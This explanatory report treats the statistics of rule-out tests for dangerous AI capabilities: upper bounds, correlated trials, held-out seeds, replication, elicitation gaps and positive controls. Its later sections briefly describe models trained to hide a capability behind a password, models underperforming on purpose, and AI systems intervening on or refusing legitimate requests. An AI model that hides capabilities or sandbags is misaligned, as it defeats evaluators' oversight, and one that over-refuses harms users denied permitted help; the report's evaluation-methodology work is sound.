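Bhardwaj uses Holm-Bonferroni, a less conservative version of the Bonferroni correction that suits separate decisions. For example, a model might fail every trial on three dangerous tasks, with 44 trials on the first, 38 on the second and 31 on the third. A model whose true success rate was at the 10% threshold would fail every trial with probabilities of about 1.0%, 1.8% and 3.8%. Bonferroni compares all three probabilities with 5%/3, or 1.67%, and clears only the first task. Holm's method compares the smallest with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, stopping at the first that is too large. It clears all three tasks and still keeps the chance of any false clearance to at most 5%.

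A developer does not need to correct for multiple tests when making a single claim that every capability is below its threshold, provided it makes the claim only if the model passes every test. If the claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its threshold. The model would pass the test for that capability at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass nine other tests cannot make a false clearance more likely.

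Making the single claim leads to more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 2% on each of ten independent capabilities would pass all ten tests only 27% of the time with 61 trials per test, and 71% of the time with 89. With 29 trials per test, it would almost never pass all ten. A developer that plans to make a single claim about many capabilities therefore needs more statistical power in each test.

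*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that Bonferroni corrections can hide real risks, and recommends reporting results with and without them. That advice suits studies that look for evidence of danger. In a rule-out test, a correction makes it harder to report that a system is safe, so applying one is the more cautious choice.

### When the threshold is very low

Very low thresholds need a great many clean trials (trials without a success), and Kaur asks at what point this becomes hopeless. Her analysis covers passive tests, which send a model a fixed set of prompts, and compares two rates of harmful answers. One is an elevated rate, p, and the other is an acceptable rate, r × p, where r is a fraction such as one half. If n independent prompts draw no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

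Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Λ is the probability of a clean result from a model with the elevated rate, divided by the probability of one from a model with the acceptable rate. Multiplying Λ by the prior odds that the rate is elevated gives the new odds. If Λ is near 1, the result is almost no evidence either way. With 520 prompts and r at one half, Λ is 0.07 when the elevated rate is 1%, so a clean result is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. When the elevated rate is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and a clean result barely changes the odds.

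An evaluator can decide in advance how small Λ has to be, a target that Kaur calls τ. If N is the largest number of trials the evaluator can afford, a clean result can reach the target only when the elevated rate is above approximately

p_min = −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)].

With 100,000 trials and r at one half, even a clean result halves the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur gives these sample sizes for clean results at higher rates, again with r at one half.

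| What a clean result has to achieve | Elevated rate 1% | Elevated rate 0.1% | Elevated rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the rate is elevated | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep the risk of false clearance below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row is the standard for her regulator who considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times worse than a delay and initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. If each trial were an agent run at Bhardwaj's prices, even the 29,956 trials needed to keep false clearances below 5% at a rate of 0.01% would cost roughly $150,000 to $450,000.

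The boundary depends partly on the evaluator's budget, because running more trials can lower it. The sample sizes determine how strong a clean result would be if one occurred, but such a result may be unlikely even for an acceptable model. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through 915 prompts without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time, so nearly every model at that rate would fail a test that required a clean result. To tell 0.5% from 1% with a 5% error rate in each direction, the evaluator would need about 3,100 prompts and would have to allow up to 22 harmful answers.

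Kaur's calculations also show that a single harmful answer in 520 prompts can be evidence of safety. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time averages 5.2 harmful answers in 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate averages 2.6. The safer model is nearly seven times as likely to give exactly one.

For very rare harms, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and look for methods that better separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. She imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that would elicit the harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. But if the attackers also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, evaluators would learn nothing from a failure about which kind of model they had tested. The comparison also holds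 only if the evaluator counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts the attackers sent.

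## What counts as an independent trial

The sample sizes so far assume that each trial is independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by writing a few dozen tasks and running the model on each one several times. If a model fails a task nine times because it lacks knowledge the task requires, a tenth failure adds almost no evidence. The number of independent trials in such a test depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

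### Four layers of randomness

When a model tries to break into a practice server, chance affects the result in four ways. The developer trained the model from random starting values. The evaluator picked one kind of break-in out of many. Software may have generated the particular server, with its own passwords and network layout. The model also chooses its words partly at random. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a similar nested structure for the testing stage, in which each scenario contains instances and the agent attempts each instance several times.

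An upper bound accounts only for the layers that the evaluator repeated.

| What the evaluator repeats | What changes each time | What the bound describes |
|---|---|---|
| Text sampling | The model's choice of words | This model on this exact problem |
| Instance generation | Details such as passwords | This model on this kind of task |
| Task selection | The kind of task | This model on the wider range of tasks |
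| Training | Starting values, order of the data | Models trained by this recipe |

A new seed may change one or more of these layers, so "300 seeds" could mean 300 different servers or 300 attempts at the same one. The messages within one attempt are not separate trials because each depends on earlier answers, as in Kaur's attack campaigns.

### Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks

Suppose a model attempts 30 tasks ten times each and never succeeds. If the evaluator counts 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is 1.0%. If all ten attempts at a task always have the same outcome, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 9.5%. With a 5% threshold, the model would pass only under the first count.

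The 1.0% bound is correct for the model's average success rate on these 30 tasks. It holds even if some tasks are easier than others, because for any given average, a run without successes is most likely when all the tasks are equally hard. But the average can be this low even if the model sometimes solves one of the tasks. Ten failures at one task give an upper bound of 26% for that task.

A safety threshold usually concerns more than the 30 tasks in the test. Suppose a model always succeeds on 5% of the tasks the evaluator might have chosen and always fails on the rest. About 21% of random samples of 30 tasks would include none that the model can do, and running each task a thousand times would not help. With such a sample, an evaluator who ran each task 10 times and counted 300 independent trials would report a success rate below 1.0%, although the true rate is 5%. The method would therefore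 be wrong about 21% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, offers statistical models for analysing such results. According to the news site Executive Gov, the report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across a broader population of similar questions. The 1.0% bound applies to benchmark accuracy and the 9.5% bound to generalized accuracy.

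If the evaluator can do 300 runs, attempting 300 different tasks once each would therefore be a better test. If none succeeded, the bound would be 1.0% for the wider range of tasks too, provided the 300 were chosen at random from it.

### Between 30 trials and 300

In most tests, whether the model succeeds depends partly on the task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, every task has the same success rate, and if ρ is 1, the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task.

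With m samples per task, the variance of the score is larger than it would be with independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.1 and there are ten samples per task, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 samples are then equivalent to about 158 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1.9%.

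Kaur considers this a rough approximation. The design effect describes the variance of a score, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing so few successes, and the two do not correspond exactly. The effective sample size is also usually not a whole number (here it is 157.9), but the Clopper-Pearson method requires a whole number of independent trials. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which calculates the probability directly. As *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) explains, such a model gives each instance its own hidden success rate, drawn from a shared distribution, in this case a beta distribution.

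For an average success rate p, and with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the probability that the model fails all m attempts at a task is

(1 − p) × (1 − sp/(s + 1)) × … × (1 − sp/(s + m − 1)).

Each factor is the chance of another failure given the failures before it, and these chances rise as failures accumulate. Raising the product to the 30th power gives the probability of no successes on any of the 30 tasks. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%.

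| ρ | Effective trials | Bound from effective trials | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.66 | 43 | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

In this example the shortcut gives higher bounds than the beta-binomial model, so it is more cautious. At a ρ of 0.66 and a threshold of 5%, the AI model would pass using the beta-binomial bound but not using the shortcut. Kaur recommends publishing the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound alongside the adjusted one. Here the ordinary bound would be 1.0%, which could mislead a reader who saw it alone.

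### Where ρ comes from

An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a run without successes. If every result is a failure, the variance is zero both between and within tasks, so the estimate would be zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to take ρ from another model's results or assume a value.

Published results suggest that a ρ of 0.1 can be far too low. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. The variance within tasks was 34% of what would be expected if all runs were independent and had the same success rate, which implies a ρ of about 0.66.

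Even different tasks are not fully independent if they resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for maths problems made from the same template and 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. By the design effect formula, a test of 100 problems, ten from each of ten templates or repositories, would be worth about 13 independent problems for the maths and 75 for the programming.

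Using another model's ρ is risky because, as Qiu warns, ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Qiu found that ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across 129 systems tested on the same programming tasks. All of those systems solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, but a rule-out test usually involves a model that solves almost none, and that model's ρ could be quite different.

The cautious choice is to count each task as one trial, which requires no estimate of ρ. The model solved none of the 30 tasks in ten attempts each, so 9.5% is an upper bound on the share of tasks it would solve at least once in ten attempts. This is a stronger claim than a bound on success in a single attempt, and it is useful if an attacker could keep trying. The disadvantage is that bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 tasks, all without a success.

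### Clustered standard errors and small tests

The usual way to adjust for related questions in language-model testing goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, borrowed a technique from the social sciences called clustered standard errors. A standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the true value by chance. The ordinary formula treats every question as independent, and Miller's version adds a term for questions in the same group:

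SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

Here n is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different questions within a group, counted in both orders. If a model tends to do well on all the questions in one group and badly on all those in another, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

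Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one.

Miller treats repeated answers to the same question in a similar way. The evaluator averages the answers to each question and calculates the standard error from those averages, instead of pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Each extra answer helps less than the one before. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

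He also advises against making the model's answers less random just to get steadier scores. In a rule-out test this could hide a capability. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 30% of the time, always taking its most likely answer would make it wrong every time.

Clustered standard errors are not suitable for the 30-task example because, like the normal approximation, they give an upper bound of 0% when there are no successes. They are also unreliable in small tests with some successes. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions and found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model was reliable at every sample size. It uses one prior for the success rate and another for how much groups differ, and the second has a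 large influence on the bound when there are no successes.

Another common method is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole tasks or groups from the results to see how much the score changes. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used it for 15 tasks with five attempts each. Intervals that treated the attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower. But Qiu found that the bootstrap is unreliable with few groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two code repositories, and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

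Qiu's solution is to take ρ from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On tests concentrated in a few sources, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where only 76% of intervals contained the true value in the most concentrated test. It also cannot help when a run has no successes, because the ordinary interval then has zero width.

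### Two rates in the Claude 2 model card

A published result can be ambiguous even when it gives exact counts. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The model's responses to four of 328 prompts were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as a trial, she calculates a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The four cases are prompts, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so the responses to a prompt were probably not independent.

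Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive responses. That seems right for someone who asks once, but the rate per prompt is closer to the actual risk from an attacker who can ask the same question five times. A developer could report both by publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

### One model from a training recipe

Repeating tasks and samples gives an evaluator evidence about one trained model. Another model trained with the same data and methods could perform differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found this on tasks where a model has to apply what it learned from short inputs to longer ones. When only the training seed changed, the results formed two clusters, with some models appearing to make a breakthrough and others doing poorly.

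Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured how often this happens in one setting. Vakalis trained 20 small world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how an environment behaves. All 20 had the same design, data and training schedule. Vakalis then checked whether a simple statistical probe could read a property of the environment from each model's internal state. After 16,000 training steps, 9 of the 20 had crossed a threshold set in advance. The two-sided 95% interval for the share of such runs that would cross it is 23% to 68%.

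After 4,000 steps, none of the same 20 models had crossed the threshold. Even with no crossings, the one-sided upper bound on the share of runs that would cross it by that point is 13.9%, and the result did not indicate that 45% of the models would cross later. Vakalis chose a setting where earlier runs had given mixed results, and the threshold was for stored information, not a dangerous skill. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much large language models vary between training runs, but the experiment shows that an identical recipe can produce models on both sides of a threshold.

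A developer needs to know how other training runs would have turned out if it wants to apply a model's clearance to a retrained version, but not if it wants to release only the model it tested. For a claim about the training recipe, one trained model is one trial, however many tasks it attempts. Even if testing proved with certainty that this model was below the threshold, the 95% upper bound on the share of models from the same recipe at or above it would be 95%.

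## Held-out seeds and replication

Even with independent trials, a bound keeps its stated confidence only if the results did not influence the test procedure, the stopping point or the choice of which run to report. If the developer can run a test five times on different seeds and report only the run with the lowest bound, the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold rises from at most 5% to as much as 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. A reader shown only that bound, correctly calculated and labelled "95% confidence", could not tell that there were four other runs.

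This can happen without dishonesty. An evaluator might see two surprising successes, suspect a fault in the practice server and repeat the run. The fault may be real, but if evaluators look for faults only when the model does better than expected, they will remove mistaken successes and keep mistaken failures, so the bound will tend to be too low. Checking the ordinary bound after every trial and stopping as soon as it passes causes a similar problem.

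Some choices, especially about elicitation, have to depend on results. If evaluators try five prompts and report the bound for the one with the most successes, they err towards caution but raise more false alarms. With 61 trials per prompt and two successes allowed, a model with a 2% success rate on every prompt would fail to get clearance about 48% of the time, compared with 12% in a single test.

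Evaluators can avoid this penalty by keeping the strongest prompt and retesting it on held-out seeds, which weren't used to choose it. This protects the public from a developer who would report the lowest score, without holding the developer to a score that was highest partly by chance.

### A success counts on any seed

A genuine success shows that the capability exists, no matter which seed produced it or how many prompts the evaluators had already tried. But a clearance depends on how rarely the model succeeds, and evaluators can make successes look rare by choosing which runs to count.

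Kaur puts this in terms of odds. Let ε be the probability that a procedure reports a reproducible success from a model that cannot do the task, perhaps because of a scoring error. A reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. A run of failures barely changes those odds, because a model that succeeds only very rarely would probably also fail every time.

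If the threshold is whether the model can do the task at all, one verified success during development shows that the model has crossed it, even if every later run fails. One success is not enough to determine whether the model meets a threshold of a 10% success rate. Showing that the rate is above 10% also requires fresh seeds, because the evaluators chose prompts that did well on the development seeds.

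### From development seeds to a clearance

In a sound test, evaluators first divide the seeds into a development set and a held-out set. They use the development seeds to find the prompts, tools and number of attempts that produce the model's best performance. The checklist in the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is meant for this kind of work, and includes running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and exhausting the prompt techniques that might improve performance.

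In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a procedure in this way to document each change, the reason for it and its effect. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also warns that elicitation can overfit. A prompt with hints that help only on the development tasks will score lower on the held-out tasks. The held-out bound is still correct for that prompt, but an attacker with a single fixed target could tune a prompt to that target and do better.

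Next, the evaluators freeze everything that could affect the result, including the model version, prompts, tools, scoring, number of trials, decision rule, and the handling of crashes and unreadable answers. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* did this in its simulator study. It chose the cutoff for detecting a fault from five candidate values before the formal run and never adjusted it afterwards. It also published its held-out seed numbers, including 200 unused reserve seeds, so readers can check them against any record of the development runs.

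An outside timestamp can prove when the freeze happened. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, obtained one before collecting results. The protocol allowed a check first to confirm that the models responded in the right format, but Mahato set those outputs aside and started collection from zero.

The evaluators then run the frozen procedure once on the held-out seeds and calculate the bound from those trials alone. If the model is not cleared, they cannot adjust the prompt and reuse the same seeds. They can plan for further attempts on new seeds, but only if they divide the 5% risk among all the attempts. With up to five attempts, each needs a 99% bound, and the shortest test that can clear a 10% threshold grows from 29 trials to 44. Retesting a cleared model with stronger elicitation is safer because it can only take the clearance away, provided the developer accepts the new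 result.

The last step is replication, a new run of the whole frozen procedure with fresh seeds. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* ran its acceptance gate, which decides whether to release an AI-written plan, with two seeds. The limit on the rate of wrong releases, sealed in advance, was 5%. The gate released 83 plans with seed 0 and 79 with seed 17. None were wrong, which gave upper bounds of 3.54% and 3.72% on that rate.

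A second AI model in the same study had 68 plans released, none with an error. The same formula would give a bound of 4.3%, also below the limit, but the paper had labelled that run as development and gave no confirmatory bound for it. If papers relabelled development runs as confirmatory whenever they went well, readers could not trust the label.

Ideally, a different team does the replication, because it has less reason to want a particular answer and may find faults in the original servers or software when it sets up its own. Rerunning the same code on the same seeds can catch errors in the calculation, but it provides no new evidence about the model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. If that meant only that the same seeds must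 give the same result, a developer could meet the requirement by reporting the luckiest of five runs.

No laboratory or government institute seems to have a widely known rule that a clearance must rest on held-out seeds, although a company's safety framework or internal protocol may contain one. The institutes' guidance covers related matters, such as keeping test data from leaking into development.

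### Using a held-out set more than once

A held-out set stops being held out once its results influence the procedure. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly tries to improve an AI system, mostly by rewriting its instructions. The system answers questions about long chat histories. Each run drew 50 development questions and 100 held-out questions from a benchmark of 500. The program tested each proposed change on the development questions first, then kept it if accuracy on the held-out questions did not fall. This second check was needed because, in an earlier experiment, accuracy had risen by 18 percentage points on the development questions but only 4 on the held-out ones.

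However, the program used the same 100 held-out questions to evaluate every change that reached that stage. In the run with seed 101, seven changes reached it, and the program kept six. Five of these were rewrites of the instructions, with measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 percentage points when the program accepted them. The final system was only 1 point more accurate than the original. Nakajima reports that figure instead of the 9-point peak because choosing the peak "would be selection on the outcome".

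Nakajima proposes retesting the finished system on a third set of questions that was not used to write or accept the changes. Similarly, if evaluators running a rule-out test revise a prompt after each look at the held-out seeds, those seeds have become development seeds, and the evaluators need another set for the clearance.

The five main runs in *Regimes* also overlap, because their held-out questions all came from the same pool of 500. On average, two random sets of 100 would share about 20 questions, and five sets would contain about 336 different questions. If a model failed every question in all five sets, counting 500 trials would give an upper bound of 0.60%, while counting each question once would give 0.89%. For this reason, Nakajima treats the combined result of the five runs as descriptive, not as a significance test.

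Evaluators cannot always control the seed. Nakajima notes that a model hosted by another company can give different answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to remove randomness. Evaluators can still hold out task instances and treat each new request as a fresh sample.

### Combining the runs

Evaluators who replicate a run need a rule for combining the replication with the original, and they should choose the rule before seeing either result. The table compares four rules for two independent runs of 61 trials each, with a 10% threshold. A single run clears the model if it has at most two successes.

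| Rule | False clearances, true rate 10% | False alarms, true rate 2% | False alarms, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the 122 trials and allow six successes | 3.4% | 1.2% | 41% |
| Require each run to clear | 0.24% | 23% | 84% |
| Keep the highest bound | 0.24% | 23% | 84% |
| Keep the lowest bound | 9.6% | 1.5% | 35% |

Keeping the highest bound always leads to the same decision as requiring each run to clear, since the highest bound is below the threshold only if both bounds are, but it also gives readers a number to quote. Keeping the lowest bound is the selective reporting described earlier, and it raises the risk of a false clearance to nearly twice the permitted level. For a model with a 2% success rate, it even causes slightly more false alarms than pooling does.

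Pooling makes the best use of the data if both runs measured the same success rate. If one run used stronger elicitation, the pooled bound describes an average of weak and strong elicitation, but an attacker would use the strong version. Suppose one team saw no successes in 61 trials, and another team with better tools saw six in 61. The pooled result of six successes in 122 trials gives an upper bound of 9.5%, which is low enough to clear the model. The second team's results alone give an upper bound of 18.5%.

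Requiring both runs to clear would deny clearance here. Requiring an extra pass cannot raise the risk of a false clearance above 5%, even if the runs are not independent. The same is true for a single claim about several capabilities.

It makes sense to pool independent runs of the same procedure, but to require each run to clear separately when the tools, tasks or elicitation differ. Requiring every run to clear raises the false alarm rate unless the runs are larger. With 89 trials per run and four successes allowed, a model with a 2% success rate would fail to clear about 7% of the time, compared with 23% for smaller runs.

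### A confirmation that failed on new tasks

Mahato's study of AI systems that answer biology questions used corrected upper bounds and then tested the selected systems on new tasks. In each system, the underlying model could refuse a request. If it did not, a separate controller could allow the answer, add a warning to it, remove parts of it, or refuse the request. The upper bounds apply to how often the whole system intervened on legitimate requests, not to how capable the model is or how much harm it could do.

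Mahato set the limit at 20% and tested six combinations of model and controller, each with 22 possible settings for how readily the controller intervened. A Bonferroni correction for all 132 bounds set the confidence level of each at about 99.96%. The controller also had to intervene more often on risky requests than on harmless ones.

Two combinations passed, with upper bounds of 14.3% and 12.8% from 106 tasks. The 12.8% bound corresponds to three interventions, and without the correction the 95% bound would have been about 7%.

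Two of the six combinations passed, the minimum set in advance. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the model's own refusals accounted for all of their ability to tell risky requests from harmless ones. The controllers added nothing to that ability, so the two passes were not independent confirmations that controllers work.

Mahato then froze both combinations and tested them on 104 unused pairs of questions, each with one harmless question and one the system should refuse. This time both combinations had to pass. One intervened on 42 of the harmless questions and the other on 31, giving upper bounds of 51.8% and 40.9%. Both bounds exceeded the 20% limit, so both combinations failed, though they intervened much more often on the questions the system should refuse.

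Chance is unlikely to explain such a large change, because the original bounds already allowed for it generously. The more likely cause is the difference in questions. The 106 tasks were ordinary biology research problems, while the new harmless questions came from a benchmark designed to test refusals. The study that selected the two combinations had already given a warning, since they intervened on 23 and 21 of 47 harmless questions from another benchmark of this kind, but the limit did not apply to those questions.

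Mahato also planned to repeat the test with a model from a different company. The model was unavailable and the protocol did not allow a substitute, so Mahato recorded the attempt as incomplete. A rule that allows substitutes gives the evaluator another choice to make after the test has begun, although a substitute might have been harmless in this case.

### What new seeds cannot repair

Repeating an experiment with new seeds tests whether a result was luck, but runs on the same kind of task can all miss the same problem. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained small language models on an artificial language and looked for an early sign that a model was about to learn to copy repeated sequences. Forecasts calibrated on 15 training seeds were right for all 15 held-out seeds. The sign never appeared in ten models that could not learn the skill because their training text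 had no repetition.

Howe then designed another language to mislead the forecasting rule. In that language, the sign appeared in all ten models that could not learn the skill. Testing more seeds in the original language would not have exposed this weakness.

If a faulty scorer misses half of all successes, a model with a true success rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 5%. The model would be cleared 41% of the time with 61 trials and 59% with 122. Adding seeds makes a false clearance more likely because the upper bound gets closer to the wrong rate.

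Nakajima raises a similar concern about *Regimes*, where a language model judged the answers. Every set of instructions the program accepted told the system not to hedge. If the judge favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct, some of the improvement was not real, and all five runs would have shared the error.

Faults in the test environment can also recur on every seed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts, which found quality problems including refusals and faulty tool use. If a broken tool makes the task impossible, 300 seeds will produce 300 failures and an upper bound of 1.0%. Reading a sample of the failed transcripts is a better way to find such a fault than running more trials.

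Weak elicitation has the same effect even when the evaluation runs without errors. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning (further training) revealed the capability. If an evaluator used only ordinary prompts on such a model, adding fresh seeds would keep lowering the upper bound towards zero, even though the model had the capability.

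## From a bound on the score to a bound on the capability

If a model fails to break into a practice server in all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%, but that bound applies only to the model and procedure tested. A safety policy usually concerns something broader, such as whether criminals could use the model against real companies. To conclude that they couldn't, an evaluator also has to argue that the test drew out as much ability as the criminals could, that the practice servers are representative of real networks, and that the model was trying. The 95% confidence level doesn't account for the chance that any of these assumptions is wrong.

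In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators must anticipate every route to harm that an attacker might find. They consider this difficult but achievable for misuse by people. It is much harder if an AI system acts on its own, since the system might notice routes people would miss.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which Goemans and colleagues treat separately from ordinary weak elicitation. Further training on worked solutions offers some protection against both, but they warn that it can still fail to bring out a hidden ability.

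### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test draws out of a model and what a better effort could draw out. It can be far larger than the statistical uncertainty. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of one type. When another project gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that prompts a model repeatedly and lets it use tools, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

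If the original 5% had been 5 successes in 100 independent trials, the upper bound would have been 10.2%. That bound would have been correct for the old scaffolding, but it is only a seventh of the rate the model reached with the new scaffolding.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for narrowing this gap. METR sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. Ethical refusals and bugs that cut off the task instructions are "spurious" because a little training or a repair would remove them. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure. Evaluators work on both kinds using development tasks. In the final test, they leave real failures alone, but for each spurious one they must fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success.

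This choice can decide whether a model gets clearance. Suppose 60 trials produce no successes, but four of the failures are refusals. Counting the refusals as failures gives an upper bound of 4.9%, which is below a 10% threshold, while counting them as successes gives 14.6%, which is above it. Rerunning those four trials with a version of the model that doesn't refuse would be more informative than either way of counting. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

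How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough when the threat comes from unskilled people. For skilled attackers, they want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain. Even then, a government might train the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the evaluators could not match.

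### Repeated attempts

The 4.9% bound is for a single attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If every attempt has the same success rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model fails all n trials, the 95% upper bound on its per-attempt success probability p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and substituting the upper bound for p gives 1 − 0.05^(k/n). This is also a 95% upper bound, because the chance of at least one success rises with p. After 60 failures in 60 trials, it is about 5% for one attempt and 39% for ten.

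| Attempts by the attacker | 95% upper bound on at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 63% |
| 50 | 92% |

To bring the bound for 50 attempts below 10%, an evaluator would need 1,422 trials without a success. The evaluator could instead treat each batch of 50 attempts as one trial and run 29 batches. This takes about the same number of attempts (1,450) and lets the model learn from its earlier attempts within each batch, as a real attacker would.

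Attempts are independent when each one starts afresh against an unchanged target. Repetition helps less if some targets are much easier than others. A model that always breaks into 4.9% of servers and never into the rest does no better against a given server after 50 attempts than after one. For a given average success rate, such differences can only lower the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, so 92% is the worst case unless the attacker learns from each failure and adjusts the next attempt. A defender who notices the first attempt and blocks the rest would lower the chance.

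The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy in capture-the-flag exercises, where the model searches a target system for a hidden string of characters and, as Goemans and colleagues point out, either finds it or does not. It is also easy in a real break-in, because the attacker can see that they have gained access. But an amateur who asks for 50 sets of instructions for making a pathogen might receive one correct set and have no way to identify it. Picking one at random gives the same chance of success as asking once. Trying all 50 in a laboratory would improve the odds but take time, materials and skill.

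Attempts are only one of the resources an attacker can use. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of spending, which can be measured in money, tokens or time. An upper bound from one test applies to one level of spending. If extra spending never lowers the score, the bound also covers attackers with smaller budgets, but not those with larger ones.

### Positive controls

A failure is informative only if the test would probably have detected the capability. Kaur describes this with two rates. The first, q₁, is the probability that the test draws the dangerous behaviour from a model that poses the risk. The other, q₀, is the probability that it does so from an acceptable model, for instance through a lucky guess or a scoring error. Each independent run that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

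(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, as in the attack campaign described earlier, one failed run cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, a failed run cuts them only to two-thirds. Five such runs would cut them to about 13% of their starting value, which is weaker evidence than one failed run of the first test. Both tests succeed against 90% of dangerous models, so readers could not distinguish them from a report that gave only that figure.

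To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Suppose the test detects the capability in 18 of 20 runs on this model. The estimate of q₁ is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is only 72%. With q₁ at 72% and q₀ at 10%, a failed run on the new model cuts the odds that it has the capability to about 31% of their previous value, compared with 11% if q₁ is 90%. Testing the control with only a few runs therefore weakens what evaluators can conclude about the new model.

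Kaur finds that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in those models. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether the score is about right. It also suggests trying a model that hides a skill behind a password, like those in *The Elicitation Game*. If evaluators cannot recover a skill they know is there, their failure to find it in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

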